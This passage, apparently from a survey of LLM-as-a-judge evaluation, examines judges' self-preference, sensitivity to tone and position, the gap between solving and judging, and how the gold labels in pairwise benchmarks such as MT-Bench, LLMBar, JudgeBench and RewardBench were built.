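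A comment crediting an expert moved most of GPT-4o's results by less than 3 points. Comments that misdescribed the program's task did the most damage, reducing GPT-4o's accuracy on correct Java programs from 86.5% to 59.8%. When random 24-letter strings replaced the variable names, Gemini 2.0 Flash caught 51.8% of the incorrect Python programs, down from 63.5%. Having the judges write test cases first did not eliminate these effects.

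### Self-preference and predictable text

A judge may also favour its own answers when they are unlabelled, which researchers call self-preference. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues observed that GPT-4's win rate was about 10% higher when GPT-4 was the judge than when humans were, and Claude-v1's was about 25% higher when it judged itself. But GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the judges also favoured some other models, so Zheng and colleagues considered the evidence inconclusive.

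One explanation is that judges favour text that is predictable to them. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is for a particular model. It is e raised to the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens. If every token had a probability of 1/2, the perplexity would be 2, and if every token had a probability of 1/10, it would be 10. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity for that model because it gave high probabilities to the tokens it generated.

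*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) tested this explanation on Chatbot Arena conversations. It grouped pairs by the difference in perplexity between their answers and compared the judges' choices with human votes. Four of the six open-weight judges favoured low-perplexity (more predictable) answers more strongly than people did. For most of the six, whether they had written the low-perplexity answer themselves made little difference. This suggests that familiarity matters more than authorship, and that a judge could equally favour another model with a similar style.

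The six models date from 2023. Wataoka and colleagues found the same dependence on perplexity in newer Llama models but could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. Their comparison is also observational. Predictable answers may differ from others in clarity or correctness, and those differences may affect human and model choices differently.

Language offers another test, since text in a less common language should be less predictable. *Fairness or Fluency?* had seven judges choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to exam questions, with one answer in English and the other in one of 14 other languages. Despite an instruction in the prompt to ignore language, most judges chose correctly more often when the correct answer was in English, especially if the question was in English too.

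Perplexity explained only part of this preference. For M-Prometheus-14B, a judge trained for multilingual use, preference correlated with the difference in perplexity at −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9–16% of the variation. Language still made a difference when two answers had the same perplexity, particularly for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba. However, perplexity was hard to measure for these answers, and measurement errors may explain some of the apparent effect of language.

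### Separating self-preference from deserved preference

A model that writes the best answers should often choose its own, so Wataoka and colleagues compared judges' choices with those of human voters. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. The difference, 0.52, is their measure of self-preference.

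A judge with no self-preference could produce a gap of that size if human votes contain errors. Suppose a model's answer is better in 90 of 100 pairs, and human voters identify the better answer 85% of the time. On average, they will prefer the model's answer in 78 pairs and the other answer in 22, and they will be wrong in 13.5 of those 22. A perfect judge would agree with them on 98% of the 78 pairs but only 39% of the 22, for a measured bias of 0.59. In the actual data, GPT-4's answers won most of the human votes, so its 0.52 may partly reflect such errors.

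*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a stricter baseline for self-preference. If a judge answered 90 to the question about the months and now prefers its own answer to another model's 92, it may be repeating a mistake about how many days the months have rather than favoring its own answer. To separate the two, the method replaces the judge's wrong answer with a similarly wrong one from a model of comparable ability. If the judge chooses its own wrong answers over correct ones in 40% of such pairs and the other model's wrong answers in 37%, only the 3-point difference counts as self-preference.

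Recent studies with controls for quality disagree about how much self-preference remains:

- *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had ten judges give scores with a rubric. They appeared to favour their own work, but the gap came from real differences in quality and from two judges that gave inflated scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, and nearly every other judge also rated its work highly. With these factors controlled, the study found no significant self-preference on average, although the judges varied considerably.
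- Zarei and colleagues found no overall self-preference in gpt-oss-120b, which both wrote and judged summaries, when they compared it with the other judges.
- *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found self-preference in every judge it tested on answers to medical questions. It was strongest in two GPT models, Terra and Sol.

*Who Judges Matters* (2026) also cites earlier work that adjusted for answer quality and still found that judges favoured models from their own family. A judge from the same company as one of the models it compares may therefore be a poor choice, even if it never evaluates its own answers.

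In the medical study, whether Terra appeared to favor its own answers depended on the measure. Terra ranked its own answers above 93.7% of competing answers, but it was the second-best model overall, so much of that preference may have reflected the quality of its answers. In points, Terra seemed to be biased against itself, because it scored its own answers 0.75 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 5, than a comparison with the other judges would predict. Both results are possible if Terra scores every answer strictly and its competitors' answers most strictly.

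For this reason, the study's main measure compares the rank a judge gives its own answer with the rank other judges give the same answer. Ranks are unaffected by how strictly each judge marks. But if the other judges also move their own answers up the list, they push some of the others down, so the measure slightly overstates how much a judge favors its own answer.

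## Why a judge falls back on surface features

A judge might prefer the flat answer of 90 days to the hedged answer of 92 for at least three reasons. It may not have worked out the number of days. It may have worked it out but given it less weight than the tone. Or, because the bare instruction never defines "better", it may compare some pairs on correctness and others on how direct the answers sound. All three lead to the same verdict but need different remedies. For example, a reference answer helps a judge that cannot do the sum, but helps less when the judge can do it and still favours tone.

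### Correctness and surface features in one model

In the log-odds model, d has so far stood for the judge's whole estimate of how much better one answer is. We can split it into a correctness term and a surface term. Ignoring position, the log-odds of choosing answer A are then

w × m + s

Here m is the strength of the judge's evidence that A is the correct answer, w is the weight the judge gives that evidence, and s is the combined effect of tone, length, formatting and style in favour of A (negative if they favour B). Position would add the term b introduced earlier.

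Let A be the hedged answer of 92 days:

| Evidence for 92 (m) | Weight on correctness (w) | Surface pull (s) | Log-odds of 92 | Probability of 92 | Verdict at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | −0.5 | 3.5 | 0.97 | 92 |
| 0.2 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0.43 | 90 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.48 | 90 |
| 4 | 1 | −5 | −1 | 0.27 | 90 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.27 | 90 |

A surface pull of 0.5 barely matters when the correctness term is 4, but it decides the verdict when that term is 0.2 or 0.4. A small pull can therefore reverse a correct verdict only if w × m is close to zero, either because the judge has little evidence or because it gives the evidence little weight. A pull of 5 outweighs even strong evidence. In the last row, the judge got the sum wrong, and no surface feature is involved.

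If the criterion shifts, w and s vary from pair to pair. Researchers can't see any of this in a verdict or its probability, since the last two rows have identical log-odds. They have to measure something else, such as whether the model can solve the question by itself.

### Solving a question and judging its answers

If models misjudged pairs mainly because they could not solve the questions, a model should judge about as well as it solves. Tan and colleagues tested this by asking four models to answer the 350 JudgeBench questions directly. The table compares the percentage of questions each model solved with the percentage of pairs it judged correctly.

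| Model | All: solving | All: judging | Mathematics: solving | Mathematics: judging | Coding: solving | Coding: judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.57 | 56.57 | 58.93 | 75.00 | 73.81 | 59.52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.57 | 64.29 | 60.71 | 66.07 | 88.10 | 64.29 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.71 | 56.86 | 67.86 | 69.64 | 66.67 | 50.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.29 | 47.14 | 37.50 | 64.29 | 64.29 | 26.19 |

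(The paper gives Llama's solving score in mathematics as 63.27 and in reasoning as 67.86. Only the reverse fits the number of questions in each category, so the table here uses 67.86.)

The overall solving and judging scores are close for three of the four models, and Tan and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are highly correlated. But the percentages have different baselines. A solver that guesses among ten options is right 10% of the time. A judge gets credit only if it picks the correct answer in both orders, or in one order with a tie in the other, so a judge that tossed a coin for every call would score 25%. The judges also used the Arena-Hard prompt, which has them write their own answer before judging. With the bare prompt, GPT-4o judged 50.86% of the pairs correctly, almost 4 points below its solving score.

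Mathematics and coding depart from the overall pattern in opposite directions. Every model judged mathematics answers correctly more often than it solved the problems, though Llama's advantage was only one question. Tan and colleagues suggest that logical errors in mathematics are easier to spot. In coding, every model solved the problems more often than it judged the answers correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a working program for 88% of the questions but identified the working program in only 64% of the pairs, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged about as well as chance. There are only 42 coding pairs, but the gaps of 14 to 38 points are too large to come from one or two pairs. A lack of coding ability cannot explain why these models so often failed to recognise a correct program.

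Similar averages could also hide failures on individual questions. In *S2J*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that models misjudged a pair of answers on 14.9% to 35.2% of the problems they had solved, depending on the model. When the prompt supplied the correct answer, judges of quite different ability all reached about 95% accuracy. Judging evidently depends largely on knowing the correct answer, but models that can find that answer do not always use it when they judge.

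In one example, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the question asks for the sum of the coordinates of a point that must lie on y = f(x). Substituting gives 7 = 3f(8) + 1, so f(8) = 2, the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, derived this when it solved the problem itself. When it judged two answers to the same problem, it described the wrong answer, 4, as accurate, criticised the derivation of 10, and chose 4.

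Some of the measured gap may come from problems the model solved by luck. Qwen2.5-7B misjudged 44.5% of the problems it had solved on GPQA, a multiple-choice science exam where a guess is sometimes right. The figure was 33.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Luck is a less likely explanation for the problem above, because the model wrote out a valid derivation.

Zheng and colleagues had noticed the same failure in 2023, when GPT-4 misjudged answers to an elementary mathematics question that it could solve when asked separately. They concluded that the answers in the prompt had misled it. They also tested GPT-4 on ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases with the default prompt and in 6 of 20 with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

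m depends on the prompt as well as the judge. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to models being worse at solving problems while they are judging. A call that asks only for a verdict probably makes m even smaller for an ordinary chat model, because the model can't write out the calculation first.

### What judges notice and how they weigh it

A judge could also correctly detect how two answers differ and still choose the worse one. To separate what judges detect from how they weigh it, Cao and colleagues asked 21 judges for an overall choice on 50,013 pairs. In separate calls, they asked which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as specificity, humour, verbosity and factual accuracy. They asked each attribute question with the answers in both orders and kept a comparison only if both orders gave the same result.

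Leaving out two small judges with severe position bias, pairs of judges agreed on 91.9% of the attribute comparisons when they chose the same winner, and still agreed on 85.9% when they chose different winners. For one pair of answers about home workouts, eight judges chose A and eleven chose B. All 19 found B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent reply about insight found A more insightful, so they apparently differed on which quality mattered more.

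Judges that picked different winners often also disagreed about which answer was more correct. Across all 21 judges, they agreed on 66.0% of comparisons of final-answer correctness and 64.2% of comparisons of factual accuracy, where random replies would agree half the time. Different priorities cannot explain these disagreements. If the two answers differed in accuracy, at least one judge in each disagreement was wrong about which was more accurate.

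The 85.9% also depends heavily on the rule about consistent replies. When two judges picked different winners, only 22% of their attribute comparisons passed this rule, and only 9.9% did for final-answer correctness. With one reply per attribute, which is closer to a single-shot verdict, agreement fell to 69.5%. On a matched set of pairs, also with one reply per attribute, judges agreed no more often about attributes (76.5%) than about the overall winner (76.7%).

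Cao and colleagues next estimated how much each attribute counted for each judge. Each attribute has the value +1 if A has more of it, −1 if B has more, and 0 if the judge's replies were unclear. A logistic regression multiplies each value by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and treats the total as the log-odds that the judge chooses A. These regressions predicted about 82% of the judges' choices.

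The weights differ between judges, with an average correlation of 0.61, but each judge's weights are stable when fit on different halves of the data. Part of the difference between judges remained when every regression used the same attribute judgments. In those regressions, Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness, and Mistral Small 24B gave its largest positive weight to formatting.

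Most judges gave surface features little weight. On average, final-answer correctness had 3.9 times the weight of a typical attribute, while confidence and verbosity had 0.8 times, hedging 0.6 and formatting 0.4. This fits a small s. However, verbosity overlaps with elaboration, detail and informativeness, so the regression may split the effect of length across several weights. A judge's reply about correctness may also depend on how confident the answer sounds, which would count the effect of tone as correctness.

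The weights summarise a judge's behaviour. Cao and colleagues say that the weights do not describe its internal computation, and nothing suggests that a model compares answers on 87 attributes before it returns a label. Treating a judge's preference as a sum of separate terms is also a simplification, since a judge may favour brevity on one question and detail on another.

Still, judges seem to have information that their verdicts do not reflect. When Cao and colleagues kept the attribute judgments but fitted new weights to each dataset's labels, average agreement with those labels on unseen pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and every judge improved. Many of the labels record human preferences, so the gain is not purely in correctness.

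Direct evidence from inside the models supports the same explanation. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on 64 open-weight judges. On adversarial pairs, the probe matched human labels clearly more often than the judges' own verdicts did. This advantage largely disappeared on rubric tasks where surface features did not predict the label. A probe can show that information is present in the activations, but not whether the judge used it for its verdict. Jeong and colleagues' reading of 100 wrong verdicts suggests that judges sometimes fail to use what they detect. In 64 of them, the judge had described the flaw in the worse answer and chosen that answer anyway.

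### Does the criterion shift from pair to pair?

A judge given no criterion may apply different standards to different answers to the same question, which Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) call "situational preference" in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* They collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had 13 judges compare all 15 possible pairs in both orders. Six models of different ability wrote the answers in the easy set, while one model wrote all six in the hard set.

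They measured two kinds of inconsistency. The first is the share of pairs that get conflicting verdicts when the two answers are shown in the opposite order. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent judge, this was 7.2% on the easy set and 25.0% on the hard set. The second is the smallest number of a question's 30 verdicts that would have to change to produce a coherent ranking, with ties allowed. A judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, for example, has no coherent ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts needed 1.1 changes per question on the easy set and 4.1 on the hard set.

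Feng and colleagues tested whether shifting standards were responsible by having the judge write one rubric for each question and apply it to every pair. The share of conflicting pairs fell by 16.1% and the number of changes by 11.0%, relative to judging without a rubric. They conclude that current judges show extreme situational preference.

Their own figures support a weaker conclusion. Reversing the order leaves the question and both answers the same, so a conflict between the two orders points to position bias or random variation rather than a new standard for each new pair. The ranking measure can detect contradictions across pairs, but each conflicting pair also adds at least one change to the count. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard set, conflicts on 25.0% of 15 pairs account for at least 3.75 of the 4.08 changes, which leaves about 0.33 for contradictions across pairs. The true number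 may be higher, because a conflicting pair can hide such a contradiction, but most of the measured inconsistency comes from within pairs.

The rubric may also have helped by making the judge think about the question first. Comparing one rubric per question with a new rubric for every pair would separate this effect from the effect of a fixed standard, since only the single rubric keeps the standard the same across pairs.

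A judge also does not always apply the criteria stated in its prompt. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study with nearly the same title as the 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues, reversed the meaning of rubric criteria for 1,000 health conversations while leaving the answers unchanged. The verdict should have reversed every time, but it did so in only 16.8% of cases in the Gemma part of the test and 32.2% in the Llama part. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been poor reversals even though the researchers checked them by hand. The remaining failures suggest that these judges relied on a general impression of the answers and largely ignored the wording of the rubric.

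A more consistent standard can also be a bad one. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics made judges agree more with each other but not with people. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a test in which naively generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 55.6% to 42.9%. Some errors therefore plausibly arise because the bare instruction gives no criterion, but having the model supply its own does not reliably remove them.

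### Where the combined model fits and where it fails

The combined model accounts for the tie-breaker effects of assertive wording in PolyJudge-Uncertain and expanded answers in Soumik's test. In both cases, the two answers had much the same content, so the correctness term was close to zero.

*Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of human-written puzzles, reports a case from pointwise grading. When the reference solutions were fragmentary, Claude Opus 4.8 favoured answers from its own model family by 1.4 points compared with other judges. With clean references, the preference disappeared. The effect is small, but it is in the expected direction, because a judge with a clear reference has less need to rely on style.

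The model can also separate two reasons why some judges are easier to sway, which are a stronger pull from the surface feature and a starting point closer to an even choice. In EMBER, hedging only the correct answer lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy by 30 points and GPT-4o's by 5. In log-odds, those drops are about 1.34 and 0.61. The pull was therefore roughly twice as strong for Llama-3-8B, but its accuracy fell six times as much because GPT-4o started much further from an even choice. This estimate is rough because it treats all pairs as equally hard.

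A small effect from surface features does not explain other results. One sentence praising the tone of a computer program moved a judge's log-odds by 5.3, enough to override a strong preference. In the wrong verdicts where a judge named the flaw in its own explanation, it seems to have given correctness little weight. The effect of answer order also seems to vary from pair to pair, as the flips recorded by Shaik and colleagues suggested.

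Even the direction of the effect can change, since confident wording counted against answers in EMBER and counted in favor of them in the study by Tapwal and colleagues. An evaluator therefore has to measure s for a particular judge, prompt and kind of wording. If the evaluator chooses w, m and s after seeing the verdict, the formula can fit any result, so it doesn't explain the verdict.

### Training on human preferences as a possible cause

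Judges may have learned to favour surface features from human preferences. Developers train chat models on these preferences, and people can be swayed by confident or elaborate answers. Some circumstantial support comes from earlier work, cited in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), showing that reward models, whose scores guide preference training, also favour longer answers. Zheng and colleagues suspected that position bias comes from either the training data or the way these models process text from left to right, and left the question for later work.

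Further training changes how models judge. On Feng and colleagues' hard set, Qwen2.5-7B gave conflicting verdicts on 81.5% of pairs, while M-Prometheus-7B, a version of it trained for judging, did so on 52.8%. JudgeLRM-3B, another trained judge, gave conflicting verdicts on 75.7% of pairs, up from 68.7% for its base model. Feng and colleagues attribute this increase to biases in JudgeLRM-3B's training data, but they did not test this by varying the data.

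Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to judge using mathematics and knowledge questions, both with and without an additional set of human preferences. Adding the preferences raised accuracy on pairs with a checkable answer from 63.1% to 65.5%. The share of problems that the model solved but misjudged barely changed, from 21.0% to 21.1%. Human preferences did not visibly harm the model's ability to judge correctness in this experiment, but the researchers did not measure the effect of tone or length.

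Simple imitation of people also has trouble explaining some of the differences between judges and people. Four of the five judges in Soumik's study chose markdown far more often than the two human annotators did. In EMBER, hedges lowered the scores that judges gave but hardly affected human raters, although those raters had the reference answers. Training could still explain these differences if it exaggerates a mild human preference.

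The idea that judges learn to rely on surface features from training on human preferences is still a conjecture. A direct test would train copies of one model on preference datasets that differ only in how often the preferred answer is longer or more confident, then compare how the copies judge pairs of answers with the same content.

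## Where the gold labels in pairwise benchmarks come from

Most of the error rates above measure how often a judge disagrees with a gold label, and what a disagreement means depends on where the label came from.

### Votes from people

For MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues wrote ten questions in each of eight categories, such as writing, coding and mathematics, and collected answers from six models. Raters earned $20 for judging 20 questions. Their instructions closely followed GPT-4's prompt, with an added request to use the tie button sparingly. Raters could look at a reference solution for some mathematics and reasoning questions.

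An MT-Bench label is often the choice of one or two people. The comparison with GPT-4 on the opening questions used 1,343 votes on what appear to be 821 pairs, or about 1.6 votes per pair.

On Chatbot Arena, visitors vote on conversations they have just had. This makes the questions more realistic, but each conversation has only one voter, so nobody can measure how often a second person would have made the same choice.

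### What 81% agreement means

On MT-Bench's opening questions, two raters gave the same verdict 63% of the time when ties counted as a verdict, and 81% of the time when both picked a winner. Random verdicts would agree 33% and 50% of the time, respectively. Agreement was lower with ties included because raters often disagreed about whether a pair was tied. The vote counts imply that when at least one of two raters declared a tie, both did in only about 27% of cases.

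A judge can agree with raters more often than they agree with each other. GPT-4 agreed with individual raters 85% of the time when neither side called a tie, compared with 81% between raters. Suppose three raters vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of raters agrees, but a judge that picks A agrees with two of the three raters. Zheng and colleagues therefore also compared individual votes with the majority vote and found 90% agreement without ties. A judge that must pick a winner for every pair of answers cannot agree with those votes more often than the majority does.

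A simple model gives almost the same limit. If each rater independently matches a shared preference with probability p, two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Setting this equal to 0.81 gives p ≈ 0.89, so a judge that always returned the shared preference would match a single rater about 89% of the time.

These figures measure how often raters share a preference, not how many of the labels are correct. Two raters may agree because both missed the same factual error. They may also disagree without either being mistaken, because they value humour and rigour differently.

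When a rater disagreed with GPT-4, the website displayed GPT-4's explanation. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. They may have noticed something they had missed or deferred to a confident explanation. If the changed votes entered the published labels, they would make GPT-4 look more accurate than it was.

### Expert labels on deliberate traps

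Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) objected in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* that many preference labels record only personal taste. In one pair from AlpacaFarm, the task is to write a yes-or-no question. One answer asks whether the reader had lunch, and the other asks whether the reader attended the meeting. Both follow the instruction, but the dataset labels the lunch question as better.

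Their own benchmark, LLMBar, has 419 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other does not. They took 100 of these from existing datasets, after rewriting or discarding pairs with no objective winner. The other 319 are the attractive-looking traps that Jeong and colleagues used, which Zeng and colleagues built in four ways:

- In 134 pairs, the worse answer responds to a similar instruction from the same dataset. For example, the real instruction asks for the surface area of a cube with side 4, and the better answer is just "96". The worse answer is a polished explanation of the general formula that never gives the number.
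- In 92 pairs, GPT-4 wrote the similar instruction and ChatGPT answered it. One question asks what "smaller fish to fry" means, and the worse answer explains "bigger fish to fry".
- In 47 pairs, GPT-4 wrote an answer that was supposed to look right without being helpful. Most of its attempts were either correct or obviously wrong, so few were usable.
- The researchers wrote the last 46 pairs by hand. One asks what happened in Catalonia on 1 October 2017. The better answer says there was an independence referendum, while the worse one describes the region at length without mentioning it.

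Four judges based on ChatGPT then compared the two answers in each automatically generated trap, in both orders. The researchers dropped a trap if most of the eight verdicts matched the intended label. This selected for traps that are hard for ChatGPT, so accuracy on them is weak evidence of how often a judge errs on ordinary pairs.

This filter also tends to keep pairs whose intended label is wrong, because a judge that chooses correctly will disagree with that label. The cube pair was almost one of these. The model that wrote the short answer had given 144, and the researchers changed it to 96 when they checked the surviving pairs by hand. Without that check, the benchmark could have ended up with many wrong labels.

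Pairs of co-authors who had not built the LLMBar dataset judged 80 examples to test the finished labels, and they agreed on 75 (94%). The fairer comparison is with MT-Bench's 81% agreement without ties. Zeng and colleagues instead use MT-Bench's 63% and give chance as 50%, but the 63% includes ties, which lower chance to 33%. The LLMBar annotators also had an advantage because they were experts on the same project and applied a single criterion.

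A few labels are still debatable. For the instruction "Make up a nickname for me", the reply labelled better first asks the user for an interesting fact about themselves, while the other offers the nickname "Nickname". The second reply is useless, but it is the only one that supplies a nickname.

### Checkable answers

For JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues avoided relying on opinion by starting from questions that a program can grade. They built the knowledge pairs as follows:

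1. They drew 100 questions from each of the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 university-level multiple-choice questions with up to ten options.
2. GPT-4o answered each question several times. The total of 7,000 answers to 1,400 questions implies five answers each.
3. A program extracted the final letter of each answer and compared it with the answer key. To make the letter easy to find, the prompt told GPT-4o to write it five times in a row.
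4. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the same answers with the key in view. The researchers discarded any answer on which the two graders disagreed.
5. They kept the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, which left 347 of the 1,400, and paired a right answer with a wrong one.
6. They randomly selected 11 pairs from each subject, for a total of 154.

The other pairs come from sources that add new questions to limit leakage into training data. LiveBench, which combines puzzles and competition problems, supplied 98 reasoning pairs and 56 mathematics pairs. LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, supplied 42 coding pairs. The benchmark has 350 pairs in all.

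The second grader in step 4 catches formatting errors. In one case, GPT-4o chose the correct option, I, but wrote "IIIIi", and the program marked the answer wrong. The two graders agreed on 97.7% of GPT-4o's 7,000 answers, leaving about 160 in dispute. Step 5 would have magnified this small problem, because a single badly formatted reply would make a question that GPT-4o always answered correctly seem to have a wrong answer. The disputed answers could have added as many as 160 such questions to a pool of about 350.

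GPT-4o wrote both answers in every pair. If the answers had come from several models, many of the wrong ones would have come from weaker models and been easy to spot. A judge could also have used differences in style as a clue, or favoured its own answers. With a single source, the correct answers average 562 tokens and the wrong ones 561, so a judge is unlikely to gain much by always picking the longer answer, though individual pairs can still differ in length.

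However, the pairs are unusually hard for the model that wrote them, because they come only from questions on which it was inconsistent. Tan and colleagues tested this by building another 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Claude was more accurate than GPT-4o on GPT-4o's pairs (64.3% to 56.6%) but less accurate on its own (44.8% to 53.9%). A fair comparison of judges should therefore leave out the model that wrote the answers.

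For multiple-choice questions, the labels also don't measure the quality of the reasoning, because the program checks only the final letter. A lucky guess passes, so some answers labeled correct may contain worse reasoning than the wrong answers they are paired with. A judge that chose the better-reasoned answer in such a pair would be scored as wrong.

### Mixed and style-controlled sets

*RewardBench* (2024) gives each prompt one chosen and one rejected answer. It draws largely on earlier datasets, including MT-Bench and LLMBar. Other parts pair correct mathematical solutions with incorrect ones, and working code with buggy code. A judge's overall score therefore combines agreement with people's preferences and accuracy on checkable answers. Because RewardBench includes data from MT-Bench and LLMBar, a judge's scores on the three benchmarks are not independent.

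*RewardBench 2* (2025) has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of them, each prompt has one correct answer and three rejected ones, so guessing scores 25%. These scores are not comparable with scores on pairs, because a judge that picked the correct answer over each rejected one 90% of the time would win all three comparisons only 73% of the time, assuming they were independent. Several models wrote the answers, so the answers differ in style, which JudgeBench was designed to avoid.

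The sixth domain, called Ties, covers questions with several valid answers. If a prompt asks for a month with 31 days, "March" and "May" are equally good answers and "April" is wrong. To do well, a model must score every valid answer above every invalid one, and the gap between valid and invalid answers must be larger than the spread among the valid ones. This suits models that score answers separately, but a judge that only picks a winner gives no scores to compare. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which asked judges to choose the best of the four answers, left out this domain and used the other 1,763 prompts.

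*RM-Bench* (2024) deliberately varies the style of answers in chat, code, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote both the chosen and the rejected answer, and the benchmark includes versions of both in different styles. An evaluator can therefore pair a plain correct answer with an elaborate wrong one, then swap the styles. If the judge is less accurate when the wrong answer is the elaborate one, style must be affecting its verdicts. The safety pairs are less well controlled because a small Llama model without safety restrictions wrote the harmful answers, and a judge may recognize them by their style.

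### Labels made by damaging an answer

A developer can also create a label by making a good answer worse. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) did this in English, Hindi, Arabic and Swahili, starting with ten reference answers in each language. A program made ten damaged versions of each answer by cutting the ending, shuffling the sentences, changing the numbers, deleting names or repeating sentences, each at two levels of severity. Pairing each version with its original gives 100 pairs per language, and the gold label always favours the original.

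The method is cheap and needs no human raters. It also tests for specific weaknesses, such as a preference for longer answers, since the version with repeated sentences is longer but worse. KC describes the labels as correct by construction, provided the damage really lowers the quality.

When a program creates the worse answer in a pair by damaging the original, the label can be wrong if the damage doesn't make the answer worse. For example, cutting the last sentence of "There are 92 days. I hope this helps!" arguably improves it. Other edits can leave the answer unchanged, such as shuffling the sentences of a one-sentence answer or changing the numbers in an answer that has no digits. Unless the program discards such cases, the pair contains two identical answers and a label that favours one of them. Deleting names is also harder in Hindi and Arabic, because the program relies partly on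 capital letters, which these scripts don't have. Some of the apparent differences between languages could therefore come from how well the program damaged the answers.

The 100 pairs per language come from only ten answers, so the sample is smaller than it looks, even when the labels are right. KC acknowledges that the sample is too small for choosing between judges and that the test omits subtler damage, such as an invented fact stated fluently. A judge that can spot a missing ending may not be able to tell which of two complete answers is correct.

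### Labels from other judges, and longer answers

Good labels for open-ended answers are expensive, and *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) notes that many benchmarks therefore use LLM judges instead. This is circular when the purpose is to test a judge. If a model that prefers long answers supplied the labels, another judge with the same preference would score well because of it. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to a recent benchmark of long answers whose labels came mostly from an LLM judge.

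They also point out that most benchmarks contain short answers:

| Benchmark | Items counted | Mean answer length (tokens) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 419 | 106 | 49 |
| MT-Bench | 4,796 | 194 | 142 |
| RewardBench | 8,108 | 195 | 115 |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 | 312 | 265 |
| JudgeBench | 620 | 446 | 387 |

The number of pairs in a benchmark depends on the version. The total of 620 for JudgeBench combines the pairs from GPT-4o and Claude. The total of 8,108 for RewardBench is far above the nearly 3,000 pairs that studies usually use, probably because it includes both the filtered and unfiltered versions.

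Chen and colleagues' benchmark, LongJudgeBench, has 1,944 items with expert labels, and its answers average about 9,250 tokens. Expert labels for answers that long are expensive. The team spent about $2,260 on labelling 640 research reports of about 10,000 tokens each, or roughly $3.50 per report, so the experts may not have had long to check each one.

### Wrong labels and pairs with no right answer

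Suppose 5% of a benchmark's labels are wrong and every pair has a better answer. On 100 pairs, a perfect judge disagrees with the five wrong labels and scores 95%. More generally, if the judge's true accuracy is a, the share of wrong labels is e, and the two kinds of error are independent, the measured accuracy is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

The judge gets credit when both it and the label are right, and also when both are wrong. With e = 0.05:

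| True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Share of apparent errors caused by wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95.0% | 100% |
| 98% | 93.2% | 72% |
| 90% | 86.0% | 32% |
| 70% | 68.0% | 11% |

Wrong gold labels account for few of a weak judge's apparent errors but most of a very strong judge's. Benchmarks from 2023 and 2024 may therefore need their labels rechecked before they can distinguish between the best judges of 2026, even if those labels were good enough for the judges at the time.

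The independence assumption can also fail. A judge whose errors exactly match those in the labels would score 100% while being wrong on 5% of pairs, and would rank above a perfect judge. This is a risk when the voters and the judge both prefer wrong answers that are stated confidently.

Pairs in which neither answer is better have a similar effect. If 10% of pairs are like this and their labels are arbitrary, a judge that must choose will match about half of those labels, so even an ideal judge scores about 95%. If the judge may declare a tie and the evaluator counts ties as errors, the ideal judge scores 90%.

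Developers can discard such pairs or repair them. Zeng and colleagues found an instruction asking for an "inverted" version of "The trees were covered with snow." One answer negated the sentence and the other swapped the trees and the snow, and either could count as inverting it. They changed the instruction to ask for a syntactic inversion and replaced one answer with "Covered with snow were the trees."

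Cleaning makes the labels more trustworthy but the benchmark less like ordinary use, where many pairs are close in quality and the answers' order or tone can more easily decide the verdict. A judge's accuracy on a carefully cleaned set may therefore overstate its reliability on everyday pairs.

### Leakage into training data

Once a benchmark is public, its contents can end up in the data used to train later models. A judge trained on the labelled pairs can reproduce the labels. Even if its training data included only the original questions, the judge may have memorized the answers, which helps it on this benchmark but not on new questions.

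Tan and colleagues suspect leakage in RewardBench's mathematics and coding pairs, on which the best model scored 97%. The mathematics pairs are related to PRM-800k, a dataset that developers often use to train reward models. But a high score alone does not prove leakage, because the pairs may be easy for a strong model.

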